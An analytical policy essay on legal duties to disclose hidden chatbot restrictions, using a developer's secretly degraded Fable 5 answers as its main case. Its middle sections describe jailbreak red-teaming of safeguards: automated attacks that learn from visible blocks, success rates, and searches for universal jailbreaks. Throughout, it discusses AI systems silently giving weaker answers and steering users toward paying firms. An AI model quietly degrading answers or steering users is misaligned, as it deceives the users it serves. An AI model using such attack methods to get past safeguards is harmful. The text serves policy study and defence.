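Under Article 27 of the DSA, an online platform must state in its terms the main parameters its recommender systems use to select or rank content, and why some matter more than others. It must also describe any options users have to change them. Courts have begun to enforce the DSA's rules on recommender systems. In October 2025 the Amsterdam court ruled against Meta for not preserving users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). In August 2026 a German court ordered Amazon to improve how it presents information about its recommender systems (Brandstätter, 2026, *Amazon must improve recommender transparency and reporting tools, German court rules*). Amazon may appeal.

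A marketplace that adds an AI shopping assistant would have to consider Article 27 if the assistant chooses which sellers' products to show. ChatGPT's search function is not an online platform, so the article does not directly cover it. From January 2027, however, OpenAI will have to offer at least one option without profiling for each of its recommender systems, one of the duties listed in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). Such an option would stop personalised steering, but it would not stop an instruction to favour the same bank for every user.

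Most of the other extra duties do not require OpenAI to tell users about a restriction. OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates, pay for annual independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment may extend to the chat function as a "related system". If they are right, auditors and researchers might discover hidden steering that no individual user could prove. OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements it runs, but this would help expose paid placement only if OpenAI recorded the placement as advertising.

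### The AI Act

The AI Act contains no general duty to disclose hidden restrictions. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment kept the existing ban on manipulation, added two bans on other practices, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

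#### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

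Silent degradation could count as a deceptive technique, because the developer presents a deliberately worse answer as a normal one. But most claims would fail because the harm must be significant. The importer with the translation app has a plausible case if he relied on the incomplete safety instructions and the gas poisoned his workers, but a hobbyist with slow code does not. Hidden steering towards a bank might qualify if it cost people their savings, but probably not if it cost them a little interest.

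Unlike the UCPD, the ban protects business users as well as consumers, since it refers to any person. It is still a poor general remedy for hidden restrictions, because it was written for serious manipulation.

#### Instructions for high-risk systems

Article 13 is much more relevant. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limitations. These go to "deployers", the businesses and public bodies that use the system in their work. For example, an employer that bought a recruitment tool would receive the instructions, but a job applicant would not under this article.

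An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, so Article 13 would not have covered the pesticide student or the tenant. The amendment also delays Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

#### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 50's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT notes. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The delay did not apply to the other transparency duties, according to the Slovenian regulator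 AKOS.

None of this requires a company to tell a user that an answer is worse than it could have been. A company can silently route her request from an expensive model to a cheap one and still comply with Article 50, because she knows that an AI wrote the answer.

#### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties under Article 53. They must prepare technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". Finally, they must publish a summary of the training content, but this would not normally reveal a restriction added later.

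A hidden limit on AI research is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, so a developer that did not tell its business customers about one would risk breaching Article 53, although the article also protects trade secrets. The developer owes this duty to businesses that put the model into an AI system, so it may not help the start-up that uses a model to write its own training code. Article 53 does not require those businesses to pass the information on to their own customers.

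Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The amendment expands the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A regulator could therefore learn the details of a safeguard while the people it affects remain unaware of it.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they learn | When it applies |
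|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive, Articles 8(5) and 19 | Consumers | Departures from the normal standard, and later changes to the service | Now |
| DSA, Article 14 | Users of any intermediary service | Restrictions and moderation tools, in the terms | Now, but doubtful for a chatbot's own answers |
| DSA, Article 17 | The user whose content or account a hosting service restricts | Reasons for that restriction | Now |
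| DSA, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | Main parameters of recommendations | Now |
| DSA, risk assessments, audits and data access | The Commission, auditors and vetted researchers | Systemic risks and how the company handles them | From January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Businesses and public bodies that use high-risk systems | Capabilities and limitations | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
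| AI Act, Article 50(1) | People who interact with an AI system | That they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 documentation | Authorities on request, and businesses that build on the model | Technical details for authorities; capabilities and limitations for businesses | Since August 2025; from August 2027 for models already on the market then |

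## Do safety measures stop working when they are disclosed?

A legal duty to disclose restrictions could do more harm than good if it mainly helped people get past them. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain why it had hidden Fable 5's limit on AI research. It has since stopped hiding the limit, but another developer could make the same argument about a more dangerous subject.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

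Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot usually has to try many times. If the developer shows a message whenever it blocks a request, the attacker knows at once which attempts failed and can concentrate on the more promising ones. Software can do this much faster than a person. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that depends on this kind of feedback. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the attack. If the developer instead makes the answer slightly worse without disclosing it, the attacker learns much less, because he can't easily tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake.

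Secrecy might also let developers block fewer harmless requests. A developer that expects people to probe its safeguard has to block more than the forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the extra requests a "safety margin" and describes them as very likely harmless. If attackers can't see where the blocking starts, the developer can use a smaller margin. This is probably what Anthropic meant in June when it said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly.

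The company also predicted that people would find a visible limit easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. Its full statement survives in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a copy posted by a forum user called frb1.

On this view, a developer has to either weaken a few answers without telling users or openly interrupt many people who have done nothing wrong. The developer could reasonably believe that the interruptions treat its customers worse.

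### How well the visible safeguards held up

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 offer a partial test, because users could see them from the start. The company invited outsiders to attack very similar safeguards on an older model, Opus 4.8. By 5 June 2026 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They got past the safeguards on two of the simpler tasks. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks at once. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

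Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could retry after each block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

The most relevant test used AISI's feedback-based attack, which is the attack that makes visible blocks look risky. A company called Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The safeguards held up fairly well. The company had some success in getting single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

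Other evidence was less favourable to Anthropic. Participants in the contests could not use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks. AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions, and about two more days to extend their approach to some multi-step tasks. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts.

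Fable 5's safeguards failed soon after launch. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the US export controls that took the model offline in June were a response to a jailbreak. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that this classifier might produce false positives, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that making safeguards more robust makes them less precise.

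None of these tests compared a visible safeguard with a hidden version of it, so they do not show how much protection secrecy would have added. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

A developer has other ways to make probing harder. In its launch post, Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It keeps 30 days of traffic from its strongest models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It can also suspend an account that keeps triggering a classifier, whether or not it shows the user a notice.

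### False positives before and after

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its prediction about false positives on AI research. Before the change, the company had estimated what share of traffic and of organisations the limit would affect, but not its false positive rate. The revised system card gives no estimates, only the explanation that the company put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision later. In September, Anthropic said this category had one of its lowest false positive rates but gave no number, so the rate may have risen sharply in June or hardly moved.

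The record on biology is better. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The day after the launch, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

Anthropic then rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated that figure in September and added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The system card for the next model, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives on cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch. It also states that Anthropic had found no evidence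 of a critical-severity jailbreak.

These safeguards stayed visible throughout, so a developer can evidently narrow a visible safeguard considerably within a couple of months. But we can't work out the false positive rate from the fall in fallbacks. If 100 fallbacks became 15, we still wouldn't know how many of the other 85 requests were harmless, or how many dangerous ones now get through. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but does not say how often it fails. The classifier also still blocks much legitimate professional work, including drug design.

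The drawback of visibility may therefore be mostly timing. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It chose to release the model with a broad, visible block and refine the block afterwards.

That choice counts against the security argument. Anthropic believes that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so if hiding a safeguard made it much more effective, biology would have been the obvious place to hide one. The reason may be commercial. Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers, and a crude block on machine learning would have annoyed many more of them than a block on virology. If so, the company hid the limit on AI research more to avoid inconveniencing paying users than because secrecy was especially important for that safeguard.

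### The cost of an error nobody can see

A hidden false positive can do much more harm than a visible one, so safeguards can't be compared by counting false positives alone. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 500 answers, and each user loses a working day before giving up on the result. A visible safeguard wrongly blocks 5,000 requests, but each user loses only ten minutes rewording the question or accepting another model's answer. The hidden safeguard wastes 500 working days and the visible one about 104. These numbers are invented, and if the others stayed the same, the hidden safeguard would waste less time overall when each of its errors took less than 100 minutes. Anthropic has published nothing that would let anyone do this calculation with real figures.

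Users also help correct visible errors. Anthropic lets them report a mistaken fallback with a thumbs-down in its apps or a command in Claude Code, and says the reports help it tune its classifiers. People can't report an error they don't know about. The developer could review a sample of flagged requests itself, but would often have to guess what the user was trying to do.

A user may not be able to guess why a safeguard acted. Anthropic says its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material saved from earlier conversations. A student could trigger one by attaching a paper with restricted material in an appendix she never opened. If she sees a notice, she can remove the paper and try again, but if the developer silently weakens the answer, she is more likely to blame her question or the model.

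#### Growth in scope

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* warns that a developer could gradually widen a hidden limit. Users might notice that the model had got worse but not know whether the cause was a broader safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality. The dispute over Claude Code shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which. There is no evidence that Anthropic widened its limit on AI research during the few days it was hidden, but the worry is that nobody outside the company could have known if it had.

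When a safeguard is visible, outsiders can at least count the cases it affects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, and its rank dropped from second to 94th. In another test, of longer practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had diverted work to Opus 4.8.

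The testers could separate these results because they knew when a safeguard had acted. If Anthropic had silently weakened the same answers, they would have recorded a single lower score and might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at science. According to the article, the safeguards still make it impossible to measure the model's ability directly, so notices solve only part of the problem.

#### Trust in the other answers

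Hidden limits also affect people whose answers are never weakened. Anthropic's original limit posed too little risk to someone planning a holiday to justify distrusting every answer. The safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 had better reason to worry, since they could not estimate their own risk from an average across all traffic. If they had to check every result by hand, a better model might save them no time.

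No one has measured how many researchers avoided Fable 5 in June, or whether they came back once the limit was visible.

### Who would be fooled?

The security argument depends on weakened answers deceiving the people they are aimed at. Readers of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether they would. One called the limit "security by obscurity", meaning protection that works only while opponents don't know how it operates. This reader predicted that Chinese laboratories would spend a few hours studying the pattern and then treat weakened answers like refusals. Another doubted that it would be so easy, because a laboratory that had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare the answers with. Neither had any data, and there appears to be no published test of how quickly a skilled team would notice the weakening.

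How well silent degradation deceives people probably depends largely on how easily they can check an answer. A laboratory can run training code and measure its performance. If the code is poor, the laboratory will stop relying on it, even if it doesn't know the cause. A chemist may need weeks and expensive materials to find out that a procedure doesn't work. Silent degradation is therefore likely to work best in subjects where checking is slow, which is also where it does the most damage to honest users such as the pesticide student.

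Money also affects who can detect a hidden limit. A large company can afford to compare several models and have its own engineers review the results, while a four-person start-up often can't. The rivals Anthropic most wanted to avoid speeding up were those able to build dangerous systems, and they were probably more able to detect the limit than the small teams it might have affected by mistake.

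### Explained removals on Reddit

Long before chatbots, social media companies faced a similar question of whether to tell people about moderation. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run most of the discussion groups. Moderators explain some removals and not others. The researchers examined what the explanations contained and used regression models to relate them to what users did next.

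One study found that users were less likely to have later posts removed if moderators had explained earlier removals. Explanations written by people had no significant advantage over those posted by bots, which suggests that even an automatic notice can help. The study was observational, so the moderators who gave explanations, or the users who received them, may have differed in other ways.

The finding applies best to chatbot users who run into a restriction by accident and are willing to rephrase their questions. It is much less reassuring about determined attackers, who would also learn from an explanation but would use it to get around the restriction. Reddit's moderators were mostly enforcing community rules, and mistakes there rarely endangered anyone.

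### What each level of disclosure gives away

The case for secrecy is weakest when the disclosure is only *policy-level notice*. An attacker learns very little from a statement that a chatbot restricts help with biological weapons, because he would already expect it. In the system card, Anthropic named even the subject of its hidden limit, so it evidently did not think this would defeat the safeguard.

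Policy-level notice can still make silent degradation less effective, because a rival who knows about the limit will check the answers more carefully. But the rival may also decide not to use the product for that work, which is what the developer wanted. A developer might have a good reason to describe a restricted subject vaguely if naming it precisely would reveal a little-known danger, such as an unpatched flaw in widely used software. It could still say that it limits some help with cybersecurity.

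The security argument is a serious objection to *instance-level notice*, because a message on each blocked request helps an attacker learn, and the developer may have to block more harmless requests to compensate. The question is whether these drawbacks are large enough to justify deceiving the people caught by mistake. So far, the evidence from Fable 5 suggests that a visible safeguard can be hard to break and that its false positives can fall quickly. A developer that wants to withhold these notices should be able to show, from tests of the visible and hidden versions, that hiding the safeguard prevents substantially more harm, and Anthropic has published no such result.

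*Mechanism detail* is different, because an attacker who knows a classifier's exact triggers and thresholds needs far fewer attempts. Trajectory Labs had a technique that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, and it took five days to adapt it to the launch version. A developer can gain useful time by changing the details and keeping them secret.

Critics of security through obscurity often cite the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI safeguards fit this principle only partly, because a classifier has no equivalent of a key that is short, random and easy to replace. The classifier's errors are spread through everything it has learned, and anyone who can study it closely is more likely to find them.

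The principle is still a useful warning against relying on secrecy alone, since employees leave and documents leak. It also allows a developer to explain a safeguard's general design. Anthropic has disclosed that its cybersecurity safeguard first runs a quick check of the model's internal activity, then uses a separate AI system to examine suspicious conversations. Anthropic gave AISI access to the launch version for testing but did not publish the thresholds. Users who receive a fallback notice can understand what happened to their request without knowing those thresholds.

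## How could a disclosure duty leave safety secrets protected?

Lenders, banks and social media companies also run checks that some people try to get around. Lawmakers have mostly required these companies to disclose their decisions to the people they check, but let them keep how the checks work confidential. In a few narrow cases, lawmakers have let companies hide the decision too.

### Giving the result but not the formula

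The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require an American lender that turns down a loan application to tell the applicant within 30 days. The lender must also give her the specific main reasons or tell her how to get them. The notice makes discrimination easier to spot and lets her correct a mistake in her file. The lender can't just write that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. But it can write "length of residence" without explaining how many years it wanted, and it doesn't have to disclose its scoring model.

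An AI developer could do much the same with a message such as "restricted: chemical synthesis". The pesticide student would know what had gone wrong, but a weapons-maker would learn little about how the classifier reached its decision. "Restricted under our safety policy" would be the kind of vague reason that Regulation B rules out. The comparison is limited because an attacker can send a chatbot far more requests than a borrower can submit loan applications.

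The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a clash between explanation and secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used personal data to reach its result. The agency might meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by merely handing over a complicated formula.

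The Court ruled that national law may not automatically deny access whenever a company claims a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it would rarely help someone who received vague code from a chatbot. The procedure would still suit a dispute over an AI safeguard, because the developer could argue for secrecy without publishing the secret, and the authority or court would decide whether the secrecy was justified.

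The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 (the P2B Regulation) requires marketplaces and search engines to explain the main parameters behind their rankings. Under Article 5(6), however, they need not reveal their algorithms, or anything that would "with reasonable certainty" allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. For example, a seller who knew the exact formula could push a bad product to the top. In *An end to shadow banning* (2023), the legal scholar Leerssen reads this exception as limiting the detail of an explanation without removing the basic notice. To withhold details under similar wording, an AI developer would need more than a general worry about misuse.

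The P2B Regulation still appears to be in force, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal it. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists the repeal in a separate proposal from the AI Act changes that became law this July. The repeal was pending in March, when Göhsl (2026) pointed out that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, relies on the P2B Regulation to define a search engine. Regulators have continued to use the regulation. According to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*, Italy's communications authority ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and Booking changed its own in January 2026 to meet a French deadline. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* explains that the Commission would move some of the repealed rules into other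 laws and drop others.

### Withholding the notice itself

Sometimes notifying a wrongdoer would help him evade enforcement. The duty to give reasons in Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Leerssen explains the exception by noting that spammers are persistent and well funded, and that a spammer who learned a platform had caught him could open a new account or probe the filter. The public also loses very little when a platform secretly buries advertising spam.

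The exception is narrow. It doesn't cover political spam, or truthful advertising, however much of it someone posts. Leerssen thinks it may be too narrow, because a platform has to judge whether the content is deceptive and can't consider who posted it. A new account is therefore owed the same reasons for a decision as a ten-year-old one.

Under Article 4(5) of the P2B Regulation, a platform need not give reasons to a business that has repeatedly broken its terms. A test based on past violations is easier to apply than a test of truthfulness, but Leerssen warns that a loose definition of "repeatedly" could cover people who act in good faith. He gives the example of YouTube, which can escalate its penalties after three copyright violations in six months.

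A chatbot developer could adapt this approach by showing everyone a notice at first and stopping the notices for an account after, say, 20 flagged requests in a week. Most users would never reach the limit, and an attacker would have to keep opening accounts to keep getting notices. But people who test the safety of AI models send many flagged requests and could reach the limit too, and a researcher in a field the classifier handles badly might lose her notices when she most needed them.

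American banks must report certain suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the US Treasury, and federal law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. A suspect who knew might move the money or destroy evidence.

AI developers could cite this as proof that the law sometimes prevents people from learning about a decision that concerns them. But Congress decided that the public interest required the bank's secrecy, and a government agency receives every report. Anthropic's hidden limit had neither safeguard. A developer that hides a limit decides alone whether the public interest requires secrecy, and nobody outside the company need ever learn of the limit. The bank's secrecy also covers only the report, so the customer can still see whether her payment went through.

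### Marking what has been left out

Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, developers must publish information about each new model, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the full version for five years.

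This would let a company say that it had left out how it detects requests about nerve agents because the details would help people evade detection. Readers would know that a detector existed, and investigators could later ask for the omitted details. Developers must publish certain information about a new model, including generally applicable restrictions on its use. It is doubtful that this requirement covers a safeguard like Fable's, which restricted the model's answers rather than its use, though a customer might not see much difference between the two.

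The US government has asked for something similar as a buyer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a vendor can show its ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs.

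An agency therefore gets enough information to judge what it is buying without receiving the parts that would let someone copy or attack the model. An individual subscriber lacks that bargaining power. The guidance protects the agency that buys the model, but members of the public who use an agency's chatbot may see none of these documents.

### Five designs for AI

The table compares five ways to apply these ideas to chatbots, considering each separately. The FTC column uses the standard in the agency's July draft, which requires disclosures to be clear, prominent and persistent.

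| Design | What the user learns | What an attacker learns | Enough for the FTC? | Enough under EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-level notice only | Which subjects the developer restricts, but not which answers | Very little | Probably, if customers keep seeing it | Probably under the UCPD; the Digital Content Directive may also require separate acceptance |
| Instance-level notice | That the developer restricted this answer | Which attempts failed, immediately | For the answer, but not for earlier false advertising | Only in part, because buyers need the policy beforehand |
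| Delayed notice | The same, hours or days later | The same, but more slowly | No | No |
| Exemptions for verified users | Verified users get full answers or immediate notices; others learn nothing | Little, unless he passes the check or steals an account | Not for other users | Not for other users |
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless the information leaks | No | No |

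*Policy-level notice* reveals the least for what it achieves, but it depends on people reading it. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) leaves open whether consumers would read or understand such disclosures. Some of the people affected may not be customers, so they would never see the sales page. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that under the FTC's draft, a disclosure might also have to reach people such as employees on whom a company uses an AI system.

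*Instance-level notice* tells a user when a safeguard has acted on her particular request, which a policy alone does not. This helps her if the safeguard caught a harmless request by mistake, but the notice still comes after she has paid. A policy combined with instance-level notice would probably satisfy both the FTC and the UCPD, and the developer could keep its triggers and thresholds secret. Anthropic adopted roughly this combination for Fable after June.

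*Delayed notice* is meant to help honest users while slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts, each based on the result of the last. At ten seconds an attempt, he could finish in under three hours if notices were immediate. If each notice arrived a day late, he would need almost three years. Sending the attempts in ten batches of 100 would cut this to ten days, but the developer could use that time to detect him and close his accounts.

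With a next-day message, the pesticide student would lose one day instead of a month, so delayed disclosure is attractive for work that takes a long time to check. But the importer who read an incomplete safety instruction might already have exposed his workers to toxic gas. Delay also creates legal risk. The UCPD treats information given in an "untimely manner" as an omission, and where Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies, a service must give its reasons by the date the restriction starts (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). A developer could reduce the problem with a prominent policy-level notice that messages about restricted answers arrive the next day.

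*Exemptions for verified users* work best when the developer can tell who has a good reason to ask. A hospital or a university laboratory can prove what it is, and Anthropic already reserves Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Small firms and independent researchers find it harder to prove their credentials. If the limit is on AI research, the developer also has a conflict of interest, because it would decide which of its possible competitors gets the full product. An outside body could do the vetting, but it would have to be quick enough for a start-up that needs the code within days.

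*Confidential disclosure* would let an outsider check the developer's reasons for secrecy, though it does nothing for a customer who has already received a bad answer. An auditor could compare the visible and hidden versions of a safeguard, measure how many harmless requests each one catches and find out whether the company has quietly widened the restriction. Leerssen criticises platforms for using untested arguments about evasion to keep restrictions secret. He praises the Digital Services Act for forcing them to make that case in public, so that any future secrecy would be decided by lawmakers and not "taken on faith from self-interested platforms". If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, a regulator could examine it privately and publish the conclusion.

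He also suggests separating a bare notice from the explanation and the right of appeal, which Article 17 bundles together. An AI developer with a good reason to withhold details of how a restriction works would then not have a reason to withhold the notice itself.

### A specimen notice

A company that wanted to keep a limit like Fable's original one, with no message on each answer, might print this beside the model's name wherever customers choose or pay for it:

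> This model is designed to give weaker help with building advanced AI models, including training code and chip design. It may do the same with other machine-learning work by mistake, and you will not see a message when it does.

According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a disclosure must make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". The words "deliberately gives weaker help" probably do that, although a cautious lawyer might add the company's reason. The notice is factual and takes no side in a political dispute, so the limits on compelled speech should allow a legal duty to print it.

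A notice naming the restricted subjects would work well for a start-up that trains its own models, which would then buy a different product. Someone planning a holiday could ignore the notice. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it, since Anthropic's system card already named these subjects.

The notice is also harder to misread than the original passage. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic could secretly degrade answers to suspected distillation attempts, but the passage, as quoted by Interconnects, lists distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards.

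Under the UCPD, the notice would probably prevent a misleading omission about the limit. Under the Digital Content Directive, the hobbyist in Lyon might also have to accept the limit separately or, if he already subscribed, receive an individual message about it.

The second sentence is less satisfactory. A graduate student in statistics who reads it learns that the model may weaken her code by mistake, but not whether it has. The company has not deceived her, but she still has to check everything. The safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable in June had the same problem, and better wording can't solve it.

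Few companies would want that sentence on a price list. They would much more readily print "If we restrict a request, you will see a message and another model will answer." A strict duty to describe the policy honestly might therefore lead developers to choose visible safeguards, even if the law never required a message on each answer.

### Proposals for broader transparency

The most concrete proposals come from opponents of the FTC's draft. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two digital rights groups and a third, EFF, ask the agency to withdraw the draft but propose other forms of disclosure that they think the First Amendment may allow.

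Their simplest idea is a mandatory "model card", a short list of technical facts that works like a nutrition label. In support, they cite an article by Matt Perault for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many developers already publish model cards, but in no standard format, and a study of 32,000 cards found that the amount of information in them varied. Fable's system card disclosed the limit, but where few customers would look. A required card would need a fixed line near the top for any subject on which the developer has deliberately made the model perform worse.

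The groups' second idea is to make companies disclose their system prompts. The text already exists, so companies would not have to write a new statement about their values. In a 2026 study, 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. A published prompt would reveal an instruction to favour a bank that pays the developer, but not methods that work inside the model, such as some that Anthropic used. Some prompts also contain security instructions, which companies could withhold using SB 53's system of marked redactions.

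Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF are more cautious about benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. They think benchmarks should not be compulsory yet because too many measure their subject badly, but they would use them to check claims that developers already make. For hidden restrictions, it would matter whether the developer ran the tests with its safeguards on, because scores from an unrestricted model would describe a product that customers could not buy.

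Stanford Law School's article largely takes the FTC's approach as given and focuses on how companies should respond. It recommends written policies that make any steering visible to users, whatever the reason for it, and advises companies to plan the disclosure while they design the system, because waiting for a complaint leaves it too late. None of these proposals expressly calls for a message on each restricted answer.

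### Would liability make companies publish less?

The public learned of Fable's limit because Anthropic wrote it down. Suppose two developers build the same hidden safeguard. One publishes a launch post with a list of restrictions and a long safety document, and the other publishes only a price and a slogan. In the United States, the first developer faces more legal risk, because an incomplete list can be a half-truth, while the second may have committed only a pure omission. A lawyer might reasonably advise the first developer to disclose less next time.

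Nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies behave this way. Disclosure can hurt a company even if nobody sues. In 2018 YouTube began telling creators which of their videos it had barred from earning advertising money. According to Leerssen, creators then accused the company of inconsistency and discrimination, and some moved to other platforms. Anthropic had a similar experience during one week in June.

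Investors' lawsuits in the United States raise the same problem. In 1995, Congress protected forecasts that carry meaningful warnings because it worried that companies were withholding forecasts for fear of being sued. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over half-truths but not pure omissions. Listed companies still can't stay silent, because separate rules require them to file regular reports.

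The best argument for a uniform duty to disclose AI restrictions is that a company that is open about its limits would stop losing customers to a rival that has the same limits and keeps quiet about them. If every developer had to name the subjects on which it limits its models, the silent rival would be breaking the law. EPIC gives a reason not to rely on goodwill in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which defend state AI laws against the FTC. It notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others promised the White House that they would regulate themselves, and argues that each failed to keep its commitments.

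In Europe, Article 7 of the UCPD already reduces what a company gains by staying silent. But it applies case by case, so a company can't easily tell in advance which restrictions it has to disclose.

Under a uniform duty, developers might protect themselves with a sentence such as "we may limit any answer for safety, legal or commercial reasons", which is true of nearly every chatbot and so wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Lenders would probably do the same if Regulation B didn't require them to give specific reasons for denying credit. An AI rule would similarly need to require developers to name the specific subjects they restrict, while allowing a vaguer description where the subject itself is secret.

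The duty would also do little against a company that hid a restriction and lied about it, though it would give an employee who knew the truth a clear breach to report. To protect companies that try to comply but make a mistake, lawmakers could borrow from SB 53, which bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Sayyed's proposed protection for refusals that follow disclosed policies would also give companies a reason to publish those policies. Neither protection should cover a developer that knew its list was incomplete, because otherwise leaving out an awkward item would again be the safest course.
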